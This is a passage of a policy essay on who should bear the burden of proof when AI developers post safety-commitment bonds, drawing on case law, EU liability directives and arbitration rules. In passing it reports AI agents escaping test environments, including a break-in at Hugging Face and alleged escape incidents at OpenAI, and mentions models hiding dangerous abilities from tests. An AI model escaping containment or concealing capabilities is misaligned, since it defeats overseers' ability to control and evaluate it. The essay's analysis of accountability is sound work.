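Counting mistakes in decided cases would leave out this benefit, because when a developer runs the test, there is no breach to dispute. It would also leave out a cost. Suppose the lower threshold raises an honest developer's risk of wrongful forfeiture from 0.2 percent to 1 percent per launch, and so raises its expected loss from $200,000 to $1 million. A small company that expected to earn $500,000 from a bonded launch would cancel it. Kaplow calls this chilling, and he judges a threshold by whether the harm it deters outweighs the useful activity it chills.

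He would set a low threshold of proof when the harmful act does extreme damage, is easy to deter and seldom resembles useful conduct. Skipping a test that the commitment names fits that description fairly well. Running the test but losing the paperwork is the conduct most likely to be mistaken for skipping it, and the example bond forbids losing the paperwork anyway. The case for a low threshold is weaker for broad promises about "adequate" safeguards, because an adjudicator could easily mistake a sensible new method for a breach.

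Kaplow also criticizes the usual assumption that the two mistakes are equally harmful in civil cases, calling it "essentially an ad hoc notion". He admits, though, that the figures his own approach needs would be hard to find. Those figures don't exist for a bond that nobody has yet posted. The error-cost formula can still expose what a proposed standard assumes, but it can't show that 25 percent is the right number.

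### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

Most public argument about the burden of proof in AI concerns whether a developer may release a model. Kaplow treats permission for future conduct separately from punishment for past conduct. An agency's decision on whether to license a drug directly determines whether people take it, so it makes much more sense here than in punishment to compare the harm of wrongly approving the drug with the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The agency may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefits are dramatic and the side effects mild.

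*Shifting the burden of proof*, an undated blog post, argues that AI developers should have to show that their models are safe, with a government or government-approved body reviewing the evidence. It takes as its example the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies do the research before they can sell a drug. The post gives three main reasons. A catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay in releasing a safe model. Tests may miss dangerous abilities, particularly in a model that hides them. And developers have more money, expertise and access than outside evaluators, so they are better placed to produce evidence.

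The post concedes that no one can yet say concretely what evidence would show a model to be safe. If missing a danger were 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe model, the error-cost rule would block any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Unless some test can show that the chance is lower than that, the rule amounts to a ban. The post accepts this consequence, arguing that society should err on the side of caution until developers have such tests.

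Other proposals would make developers supply more evidence without requiring them to prove safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes documentation duties based partly on aviation, where software makers must keep traceable records throughout a program's life. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which developers publish information about their models and outsiders can check it.

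Anthropic's draft federal bill would put the burden on the government. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, while the company was circulating it to lawmakers. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

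Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would need to make its own detailed argument for blocking a model, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

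Calvin has a point. The draft directs the court to weigh the formula's C1 but has no comparable instruction for C2. The $1 billion figure accounts for harm only as a threshold, so risks of $1.1 billion and $100 billion would both meet it. By contrast, judges deciding on an ordinary injunction weigh the hardship to both sides and the public interest.

The risk of political abuse is a better argument for making the government go to court. Kaplow notes that demanding strong evidence makes it harder for officials to use the law against political opponents. Hashim, who dislikes the draft, thinks it came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. This risk is a good reason to have an independent judge, but it doesn't explain why the judge should hear about only one kind of harm.

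*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough," but that wording did not address what the government must prove.

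### Proving that a promise was kept

These positions on safety don't settle who should prove a breach of the example bond. A developer could run every named test, release a dangerous model and keep its $100 million, or it could skip a test on a harmless model and forfeit the money. Proving safety means predicting what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried, whereas a breach of the bond depends on whether particular events happened before a set date. Someone can therefore believe both that no developer can prove its model safe and that every developer should be able to produce a test result.

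The distinction is less clear when the promise itself refers to danger. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, requiring OpenAI to prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy would have been close to requiring it to prove that the model was safe. Placing the burden on the developer works best for narrow promises about things that leave records.

### Objections to placing the burden on the developer

The objection that the developer would have to prove a negative applies only to some promises. If the dispute is over a missed test, the developer needs only one authentic file to show that it ran the test, while a claimant with the burden would have to prove that it didn't. The objection does apply to a promise not to put a model into wide internal use before testing it. The contract can make this manageable by specifying what evidence is enough, for example complete access logs that match fingerprints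 held by the depositary and bills from the cloud provider. An honest developer that lost its only copy of a result would still struggle to meet its burden, which is a reason to deposit an encrypted copy.

Nuisance claims are a more serious worry. Hay and Spier point out that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence, so people may sue without a good case. The size of the bond makes this worse. If proving compliance costs the developer $100,000 and still leaves a 1 percent chance of losing a $100 million bond, a baseless claim costs it an expected $1.1 million, and it would rationally settle for anything less.

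Leaving the burden entirely on the claimant can also make defendants less careful. *A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) finds, in a model, that strong presumptions in favour of defendants stop lawsuits altogether but encourage defendants to shirk by taking less care. Strong presumptions in favour of claimants do the reverse, and moderate ones produce some lawsuits and some shirking.

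A bond contract can discourage nuisance claims in other ways. It could pay forfeited money into a public fund and forbid private settlements, so that a claimant has nothing to gain from a bluff. It could also require the claimant to deposit $100,000, which the developer would receive if it produced a valid result. A much larger deposit would shut out small watchdogs with good claims. The contract could also require the claimant to show something specific before the developer has to answer. The burden would then shift to the developer partway through the case.

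The hardest objection to answer is that developers will refuse to post bonds, or will promise less. With five launches a year and a 1 percent risk of wrongful forfeiture at each, a developer that always kept its promises would expect to lose $5 million a year, on top of the cost of tying up $100 million in a bond. It could avoid this by promising "appropriate testing" instead of a list of tests. Developers already make vague promises without bonds, but a heavier burden would give them another reason to do so.

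A legislature could require bonds and fix the list of tests, which would remove both escape routes. If bonds stay voluntary, developers need something in return for posting them. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators, and suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation rules. However, somebody else would have to bear the cost of any damage above the cap.

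Good records would make the bond cheaper without shifting damage onto anyone. If depositing fingerprints and encrypted results cut the risk of wrongful forfeiture from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected loss would fall from $5 million a year to $500,000. A developer with poor records would still face the $5 million expected loss, so it would be the most likely to refuse the bond.

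## When should the burden shift to the developer?

A bond contract can place the burden of proof on the claimant at first, as in most lawsuits, and shift it to the developer once the claimant has proved a specific fact. The usual device is a rebuttable presumption. Once the claimant proves the triggering fact, such as a missing result for the biology test, the developer has to disprove the breach or lose on that point. The developer can also dispute the triggering fact, for example by showing that the model was never in wide use. How much a presumption helps the claimant depends largely on what counts as a rebuttal.

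### Presumptions that shift production or persuasion

Some presumptions shift only the burden of production. The best-known American example is *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, alleged that the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had refused to rehire him because of his race and his civil-rights activism. Employers rarely write down such a motive, so the Supreme Court let a plaintiff begin by showing four facts: he belonged to a racial minority, he applied for a job he was qualified to do, the employer rejected him, and it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer then had to give a lawful reason for the rejection. McDonnell Douglas said that Green had taken part in illegal protests against it, and Green could then try to show that this reason was a pretext.

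*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) shows how little an employer has to do at this stage. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, was demoted and then fired. His employer blamed rule violations. The trial judge did not believe this, and found that other supervisors had gone unpunished for similar or worse violations. But the judge also found that although Hicks had proved a "crusade to terminate him", he had not proved that race was the reason. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Hicks did not automatically win. Once the employer had produced evidence of a lawful reason, the presumption of discrimination "drops from the case", even if the judge later rejects that evidence.

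Justice Souter objected in dissent that this favoured employers who gave false evidence. He also thought it unfair to make an employee disprove every innocent reason a judge might find in the record. Justice Scalia replied for the majority (opinion on FindLaw) that the law at issue forbids discrimination, and that perjury has other civil and criminal remedies. A judge may still infer discrimination from a false explanation, but does not have to.

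A developer could easily defeat a presumption of this kind. If an engineer testified that she remembered running the biology test, the claimant would again have the burden of persuasion, without a log to help meet it. The majority's reasoning is also weaker when applied to a bond. Hicks's boss might have disliked him for personal reasons, so the explanation could have been false even if race wasn't the motive. In a bond dispute, the question is whether a test ran before the launch, and an adjudicator who rejects the developer's evidence that it ran has little else to consider.

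Other presumptions shift the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. Under California's Labor Code, if an employer has failed to insure against workplace injuries and an injured employee sues, the court presumes that the employer's negligence caused the injury. The employer must then prove otherwise, and one unconvincing witness won't be enough. This is a closer model for the bond than the discrimination cases, because neglecting an administrative duty triggers the presumption. A bond contract should state which kind of presumption it creates, because presumptions in US federal courts shift only the burden of production by default.

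### Injuries that only the defendants could explain

Sometimes the injury itself is the triggering fact. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer that the defendant was negligent if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the victim did not contribute to it.

The California Supreme Court stretched this doctrine in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra woke from appendix surgery with shoulder pain that developed into paralysis. Several doctors and nurses had looked after him while he was unconscious, and he could not say which of them had hurt him or how. The court held that everyone who had been in charge of him owed an initial explanation. It reasoned that "the unconscious patient on the operating table" was at least as entitled to one as a passenger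 awake in a train crash.

At the second trial, the defendants who had attended Ybarra testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found against all the defendants, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949). The rule gave the staff a strong reason to say what they knew, but it probably also made some innocent people pay damages. California has since limited the doctrine by statute to shifting only the burden of production.

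Someone harmed by an AI system is in much the same position as Ybarra, because the developer's staff and contractors know what happened and the victim doesn't. Hugging Face could have argued after the July break-in that agents don't ordinarily escape a test environment unless somebody was careless. But courts have little experience of how often careful developers lose control of their agents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 such incidents during testing, which could mean that the company was careless or that escapes are common even when staff take care.

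The doctrine is less useful when a developer skips a test. Ybarra's shoulder injury was evidence that something had gone wrong, but a skipped test may have no visible effect. Something other than an injury therefore has to trigger the bond.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has several triggers that do not depend on a visible accident. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

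The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed the date.

Under Article 9, a claimant who is already in court, and has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, can ask for relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can take measures to protect trade secrets. It can also order a party to present its evidence in an understandable form. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that a company may therefore have to organise its records for the claimant rather than hand over the files as they are. That would help a claimant suing an AI developer with millions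 of lines of logs.

Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link, but lists cases in which a court presumes one of them:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
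- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
- It presumes either or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely.

The presumption for complex cases seems written for AI, but its value depends on each country's standard of proof. If "likely" means more probable than not, the presumption adds almost nothing in a court that already decides civil cases on that standard. It matters more in a country such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true.

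The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. The directive does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be, so national law decides. Germany's code of civil procedure requires a party who opposes a statutory presumption to prove the contrary, which shifts the burden of persuasion. The presumptions would help claimants much less in a country that required only some contrary evidence.

### Which countries are ready?

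EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft legislation, and seven had taken initial steps. The firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since transposed the directive too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

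The national laws may also differ, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

In Germany, companies worried more about disclosure. DIHK (2026), the national association of chambers of commerce, warned that without closed proceedings, businesses would have to ask whether their know-how was still safe there. The government apparently expects few disclosure orders. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament, puts their cost at about €35,000 a year for the courts and €26,000 for companies.

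### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for lawsuits in which the claimant must prove fault. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* sets out the original articles.

Article 3 would have let people ask for evidence before suing if they suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them. High-risk systems are mainly those with sensitive uses, such as hiring. If the company refused, a court could order it to disclose the evidence. If a defendant in a damages suit disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

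Article 4 would then have let the court presume that the fault had caused the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. For example, if a hiring system rejected a qualified applicant and its maker defied an order to produce records about the training data, the court would presume that the data fell short of the legal standard. It could then presume that the bad data led to the rejection. The maker could rebut either presumption.

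For high-risk systems, the Article 4 presumption would not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it would apply only if the court thought the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

The Commission had considered going further. The Council of the EU's *Detailed explanation of the specific provisions in the proposal* explains that businesses reacted badly to a full reversal of the burden or a presumption that nobody could rebut. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as a more targeted way to help victims.

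### Why the Commission dropped it

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw even the milder proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reported the formal notice of withdrawal that October. The February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

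Opponents thought other laws made the directive unnecessary. The European Parliament's internal-market committee called it premature, according to the file history in the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, was also concerned about overlap with the new product rules but thought there were enough gaps to continue, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

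Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The text partly supported her, since it let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants. But the Commission had earlier predicted that countries would create a patchwork of rules if the EU did nothing. Even with national additions, a common minimum would probably have been more uniform than no common rule.

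The agent incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said members of the European Parliament were worried that people and businesses were not fully protected when AI companies' experiments caused harm. Parliament debated the subject on 22 October. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

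Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. The AI Act lets officials fine a developer, but a fine does not repay the victim. The Product Liability Directive lets only natural persons claim compensation, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. A company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover losses from a break-in.

Bringing back the 2022 proposal wouldn't fully solve this either. Companies could have brought claims under it, but its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a research model that a developer is testing on its own servers probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Van Sparrentak is therefore right to want something broader.

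### What carries over to broken promises

Both European laws deal with compensation for harm. A claimant under the example bond doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, so presumptions about causation are irrelevant. The claimant may also be a watchdog that has lost nothing, so it can't appeal to sympathy for a victim. The argument for shifting the burden therefore has to rest on the developer's control of the evidence.

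Article 3 of the withdrawn directive is the closest match because it presumes a breach of duty rather than a defective product. Two rules in the Product Liability Directive are also worth adopting. Article 9 requires claimants to show that their claim is plausible before they can obtain records, and Article 11 requires defendants to prove their defences. Under the bond, the developer should similarly have to prove that its safety committee accepted a substitute test, because it knows whether the committee did so and has the minutes.

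A broken promise may also help someone who later sues for harm. The European presumption of a defect applies only when a product fails to meet a *mandatory* safety requirement, so breaking a purely voluntary commitment would not trigger it. American negligence law is more flexible, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can already carry legal weight there because courts consider what precautions were reasonable, not just what was customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs didn't have one.

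### A presumption clause for the example bond

A good trigger for shifting the burden is a fact that an outsider can prove and that is much more common after a skipped test than after a completed one. A result missing from the deposit system can be such a fact. If the developer labels each deposited result with the test name and model version, the depositary can certify that one is missing without reading the others.

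However, a missing deposit should not be enough by itself, because software fails and people forget. The clause below therefore lets the developer respond before the presumption arises.

1. **Trigger.** The claimant proves that a covered model was in wide use on a stated date, and that by then the depositary had received no result for a named test.
2. **Answer.** Within 21 days of receiving the claimant's notice, the developer may produce the raw outputs of the test, with a record from before that date that identifies the test and that the developer could not have altered since. A cloud company's job record or an outside laboratory's file would qualify. If the developer produces both, no presumption arises, and the claimant has to prove the breach in the ordinary way.
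3. **Presumption.** If the developer does not produce both, the adjudicator treats the test as not run.
4. **Rebuttal.** The developer then has 60 days to prove that it is more likely than not that a valid run finished before wide use began. It may use any evidence, but statements by its own staff are not enough by themselves.
5. **Consequence.** A developer that fails to rebut the presumption forfeits the bond. One that ran the test but missed the deposit pays a fixed charge of $500,000.

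The 21-day deadline is slightly shorter than the one Alabama gave OpenAI to answer its subpoena, but here the developer has to find records of only one test. The adjudicator should extend either deadline if an outside company is slow to respond. The outside record has to identify the test because a developer could otherwise produce a genuine bill for unrelated computing. The limit on staff statements prevents the problem in *Hicks*, where testimony the judge disbelieved was enough to end the presumption.

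If the trigger is wide use inside the company, the claimant may not be able to prove it without deployment records. The claimant would first have to use the contract's inspection rights or find an employee who can give a date.

### A badly logged test and a skipped one

Suppose a developer runs the biology test on 3 March and puts the model into wide use on 5 March. The logging software crashes before it records the result, so nothing reaches the depositary. The raw answers are still in storage, which satisfies the duty to keep the results, and the cloud company has a record of a nine-hour job under the test's name.

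On 1 June a claimant sends a notice with the depositary's certificate. The developer has until 22 June to produce the raw answers and the cloud company's record. If it does, the presumption never arises. Unless the claimant can still prove that the run was invalid, the developer pays $500,000 for its poor logging and keeps the $100 million.

Suppose another developer launches on the same day without running the test. It could run the test in June and produce genuine answers, but it could not produce an outside record from March. The presumption arises on 22 June, and the developer has until 21 August to rebut it. If its only evidence is an engineer who thinks she remembers the test, it forfeits the bond.

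A harder case is a badly logged test for which the outside record is gone too. Suppose the cloud company has deleted its job records, and a move to new storage has reset the dates on the raw answers. The presumption arises even though the developer ran the test. It relies on staff messages from 3 March that discuss scores matching the raw answers, and the adjudicator ends up 70 percent sure that a valid run took place. The result depends on the wording of the clause:

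| Version of the clause | Test run, but badly logged and with no outside record | Test skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption shifts production only | Developer keeps the bond | The engineer's testimony ends the presumption, and the claimant has to prove the breach |
| Missing deposit is enough; developer must rebut by clear and convincing evidence (75 percent) | Developer forfeits $100 million | Developer forfeits $100 million |
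| The clause above | Developer keeps the bond and pays $500,000 | Developer forfeits $100 million |

Someone who thinks a missed breach is three times as bad as a wrongful forfeiture would accept the forfeiture in the 70 percent case, because the remaining 30 percent chance of a breach exceeds their 25 percent threshold. That position is coherent, but "more likely than not" seems a better standard for this clause. A developer that skipped the test would rarely have enough evidence to show even a 50 percent chance that it had run it, so the stricter standard would mostly catch developers with poor records.

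### What happens if the trigger is too low?

An example with invented figures shows why the clause lets the developer answer first. Suppose developers owe 1,000 named tests, run 980 and skip 20. Logging failures then keep the records of 49 of the tests they ran, or 5 percent, from reaching the depositary.

If a missing deposit were enough to raise the presumption, it could arise 69 times and would be wrong in 49 of them (71 percent). To rebut it, a developer would need evidence about its own test, so showing that most missing deposits are innocent wouldn't be enough. Developers that had done the testing would have to defend $100 million because of a software fault, and those with the weakest surviving evidence would lose.

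Suppose instead that the developer can answer before the presumption arises, and that the raw outputs and an outside record turn up in time for 45 of the 49 badly logged tests. The presumption would then arise in 24 cases and be wrong in four of them (17 percent), and those four developers could still try to rebut it. All 20 skipped tests would still trigger the presumption, assuming nobody forged an outside record.

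The real rates are unknown, and the result depends heavily on them. If developers skipped 200 of the 1,000 tests and 5 percent of the other 800 never reached the depositary, shifting the burden based on a missing deposit alone would be wrong in only 40 of 240 cases. The contract could start with the more cautious trigger and have an auditor check a sample of missing deposits after the first year. If nearly all of them came from skipped tests, the parties could drop the 21-day stage.

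## What may be inferred from records that are withheld, lost or never made?

The example bond's presumption clause covers one gap the parties can foresee, a test result that never reached the depositary. Other records will be missing for reasons no contract lists. A developer may refuse to show its launch approvals, a storage system may fail, or staff may never have turned on a monitor. The adjudicator must then decide how much to infer from the missing record.

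### Why silence can reveal the worst

The basic argument for treating silence as an admission comes from economics. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent, but would be caught lying because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best by disclosing the true number.

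Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his many pieces of data. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that he would hide only very bad news, so he discloses everything. Milgrom thought that similar models could describe courtroom battles. In the case of the bond, the argument is that a dated result for the biology test would save the developer $100 million, so a developer that doesn't produce one probably doesn't have one.

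The conclusion depends on strong assumptions that cannot safely be made about an AI developer. Grossman assumed that disclosing and checking the facts costs almost nothing. Milgrom assumed that buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something, as if they could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

### Why honest developers may also stay silent

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't reduce the company's earnings. In one, outsiders don't know whether the manager has the information. They then can't distinguish managers who are withholding bad news from those who have no news, because the latter can't prove that they have none.

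The apple seller example shows how far this weakens the inference. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay for the number they expect, and that one seller in five has never counted the apples. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because the uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. The price of an unlabelled box settles at the value of about 31 apples, and sellers who have counted fewer than that say nothing. Even if only one seller in 100 had never counted, sellers who had counted fewer than about nine apples would still gain by keeping quiet.

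A developer whose logging software crashed has no log to disclose, like the seller who never counted. Unless the adjudicator knows that a log exists, a developer with a damaging log can claim that its software crashed too. That claim is much less convincing if the contract required the developer to record every named test.

Compliant developers may also have a log and refuse to show it, because it contains trade secrets, users' conversations or dangerous technical detail. How strongly a refusal suggests a breach therefore depends on how often compliant developers refuse compared with developers in breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 disputed launches involve a breach, and that when the claimant asks for records, 80 percent of the developers in breach refuse and 20 percent of the compliant ones do.

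| | Refusals among 20 developers in breach | Refusals among 80 compliant developers | Chance of a breach after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe way to inspect | 16 | 16 | 16 ÷ 32 = 50 percent |
| Safe inspection available | 16 | 4 | 16 ÷ 20 = 80 percent |

In the first row, a refusal raises the chance of a breach from 20 to 50 percent, so under a "more likely than not" standard the party with the burden of persuasion loses. In the second row, the adjudicator offers an inspection by an independent expert in a locked room, and an assumed 5 percent of compliant developers still refuse. A refusal then raises the chance of a breach to 80 percent, which is enough even for a "clear and convincing" standard.

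The inference also depends on how common breaches are. If only five of the 100 launches involved a breach, refusing a safe inspection would raise the chance of a breach to 46 percent, so a claimant would still need specific evidence before a refusal could decide the case. Refusal rates would also change once developers knew the rule. If refusal nearly always led to forfeiture, a developer with a damaging log would have less reason to withhold it and more reason to forge a better one.

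### Withheld records in arbitration

The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) let arbitrators draw an adverse inference, but only at the end of a procedure that addresses both doubts about whether the records exist and honest reasons for secrecy:

1. The claimant makes a specific request for documents that it has reason to believe exist.
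2. The developer may object, for example because the documents are privileged, because they contain commercial or technical secrets, or because it has probably lost them.
3. The arbitrators rule on the objection. They can arrange confidential access instead of excluding the documents altogether.
4. If they order production, or the developer didn't object in time, and it still fails to produce the documents "without satisfactory explanation", they may infer that the documents would have hurt its case.

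A refusal at the fourth step is therefore closer to the 80 percent case than to the 50 percent one. Arbitrators may draw the same inference from missing testimony.

The inference that missing evidence would have harmed the party that failed to produce it is fairly strong by legal standards. Under the Australian rule in *Jones v Dunkel*, a court may infer only that the evidence would not have helped that party. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Australian Arbitration Week Recap* (2024) reported a panel's view that the international rule goes further and lets arbitrators infer that the document would have harmed that party.

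Arbitrators may still hesitate to draw an adverse inference. Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017) warned that the losing party might challenge an award that relied on one, and pointed out that most arbitration rules and laws don't mention the power. A bond contract should therefore grant it expressly. The contract should also state which fact the adjudicator may infer from a missing log, because the log might have shown that the test ran late, crashed or never ran.

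### Withheld records in US trade law

Trade officials have a harsher rule. When the US Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign company is selling goods in America at unfairly low prices, it needs the company's own figures but can't subpoena them. *Determinations on basis of facts available* (section 1677e of title 19 of the U.S. Code) gives the department two powers, which the U.S. Court of International Trade treats separately. If necessary information is missing for any reason, the department fills the gap with other available facts. If the company also failed to act "to the best of its ability", the department may choose the facts that hurt the company most.

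The department may, for instance, apply the highest duty rate from any stage of the proceedings under the same order. It doesn't have to estimate what rate the company would have received if it had cooperated. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a company must make its maximum effort, and that careless record-keeping does not excuse it from doing so.

Adverse inferences are meant to ensure that nobody gets a better result by refusing to cooperate, according to explanatory material published by the U.S. Court of International Trade. A rule that treats a refusal only as evidence of how likely a breach is can't ensure this. Suppose a contract sets a forfeiture of $100 million, scaled to the probability of a breach, and the developer's logs would prove a breach. If refusing to produce the logs suggests a 50 percent probability, the developer loses $50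 million by withholding them and $100 million by producing them.

For withheld records, the trade rule seems the better model for a bond, because a developer that kept its promise and has the records can always avoid the inference by producing them. The rule's corroboration requirement is also worth copying. When the department relies on secondary information, such as allegations in the original petition, it generally has to corroborate it from independent sources where practicable. A bond adjudicator could compare the claimant's allegation with the depositary's certificate or a cloud provider's bills before ordering forfeiture.

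### Lost records

A developer cannot produce a record it has lost, whatever the penalty. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers lost electronic evidence in US federal courts, therefore depends largely on why the loss happened. It applies if a party should have preserved the evidence for a lawsuit it was in or expected, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost evidence that cannot be restored or replaced.

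Florida Justice's *FRCP 37 Discovery Sanctions* summarises a court's two possible responses to lost evidence. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures to cure the harm, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss. If the party that lost the evidence intended to deprive the other side of it, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, instruct the jury accordingly or dismiss the case.

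Some federal courts used to draw harsh inferences when a party lost evidence through carelessness. The committee that drafted the current version of the rule, in force since 2015, meant to stop this even for gross negligence, according to National Law Review. The rule now requires what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent". The committee reasoned that carelessly lost evidence might have favoured either side.

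Another invented example shows why the cause of a missing log matters so much. Again, 20 of 100 disputed launches involve a breach. Accidents destroy 5 percent of all logs, whatever they contain, and 15 percent of the developers in breach also delete theirs on purpose.

| What the adjudicator knows about the loss | Cases with a breach | Cases without one | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the log is gone | 4 | 4 | 50 percent |
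| An accident destroyed it | 1 | 4 | 20 percent |
| Someone deleted it on purpose | 3 | 0 | 100 percent |

Proof that the records were lost by accident leaves the chance unchanged at 20 percent. In practice, adjudicators will seldom be so sure of the cause, and an honest employee may occasionally delete a log for foolish reasons, so the last figure is too precise.

Rule 37(e) would suit a bond badly. Its duty to preserve evidence begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit, and the drafting committee warns in its notes that a separate duty to keep records doesn't necessarily create a duty to preserve them for the lawsuit. The claimant also usually has to prove intent, although the developer's staff know far more about what happened to the server. The International Bar Association's approach is fairer because a party that gives the loss of a document as its reason for not producing it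 has to show that the document was reasonably likely to have been lost.

An unsuccessful attempt to destroy evidence may go unpunished. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply if the parties can replace what was lost, and *Amended Rule 37(e)* stresses that bad intent alone isn't enough for harsh measures. An employee might wipe the developer's log without knowing that the depositary has an encrypted copy. The claimant would lose no evidence, but a bond contract should still treat the deletion as a breach of the duty to keep results.

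### Records that nobody made

*Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a Michigan pottery that gave its workers 14 minutes before each shift to punch a time clock, walk to their benches and do preparatory tasks such as putting on aprons or greasing their arms. It paid them only from the scheduled start. Federal law required employers to keep proper records of hours, but the pottery's time cards didn't show how long the walking and preparation took. Seven workers and their union sued, and an appeals court dismissed the case because they could offer only an estimated average.

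The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the workers had to prove they had done some unpaid work but could establish the amount by "just and reasonable inference". The employer then had to produce the precise figure or show that the estimate was unreasonable. If it could do neither, a trial court could award approximate damages. The justices thought that any other rule would reward employers for keeping poor records. They applied the rule even to an employer that had honestly misjudged which activities counted as work.

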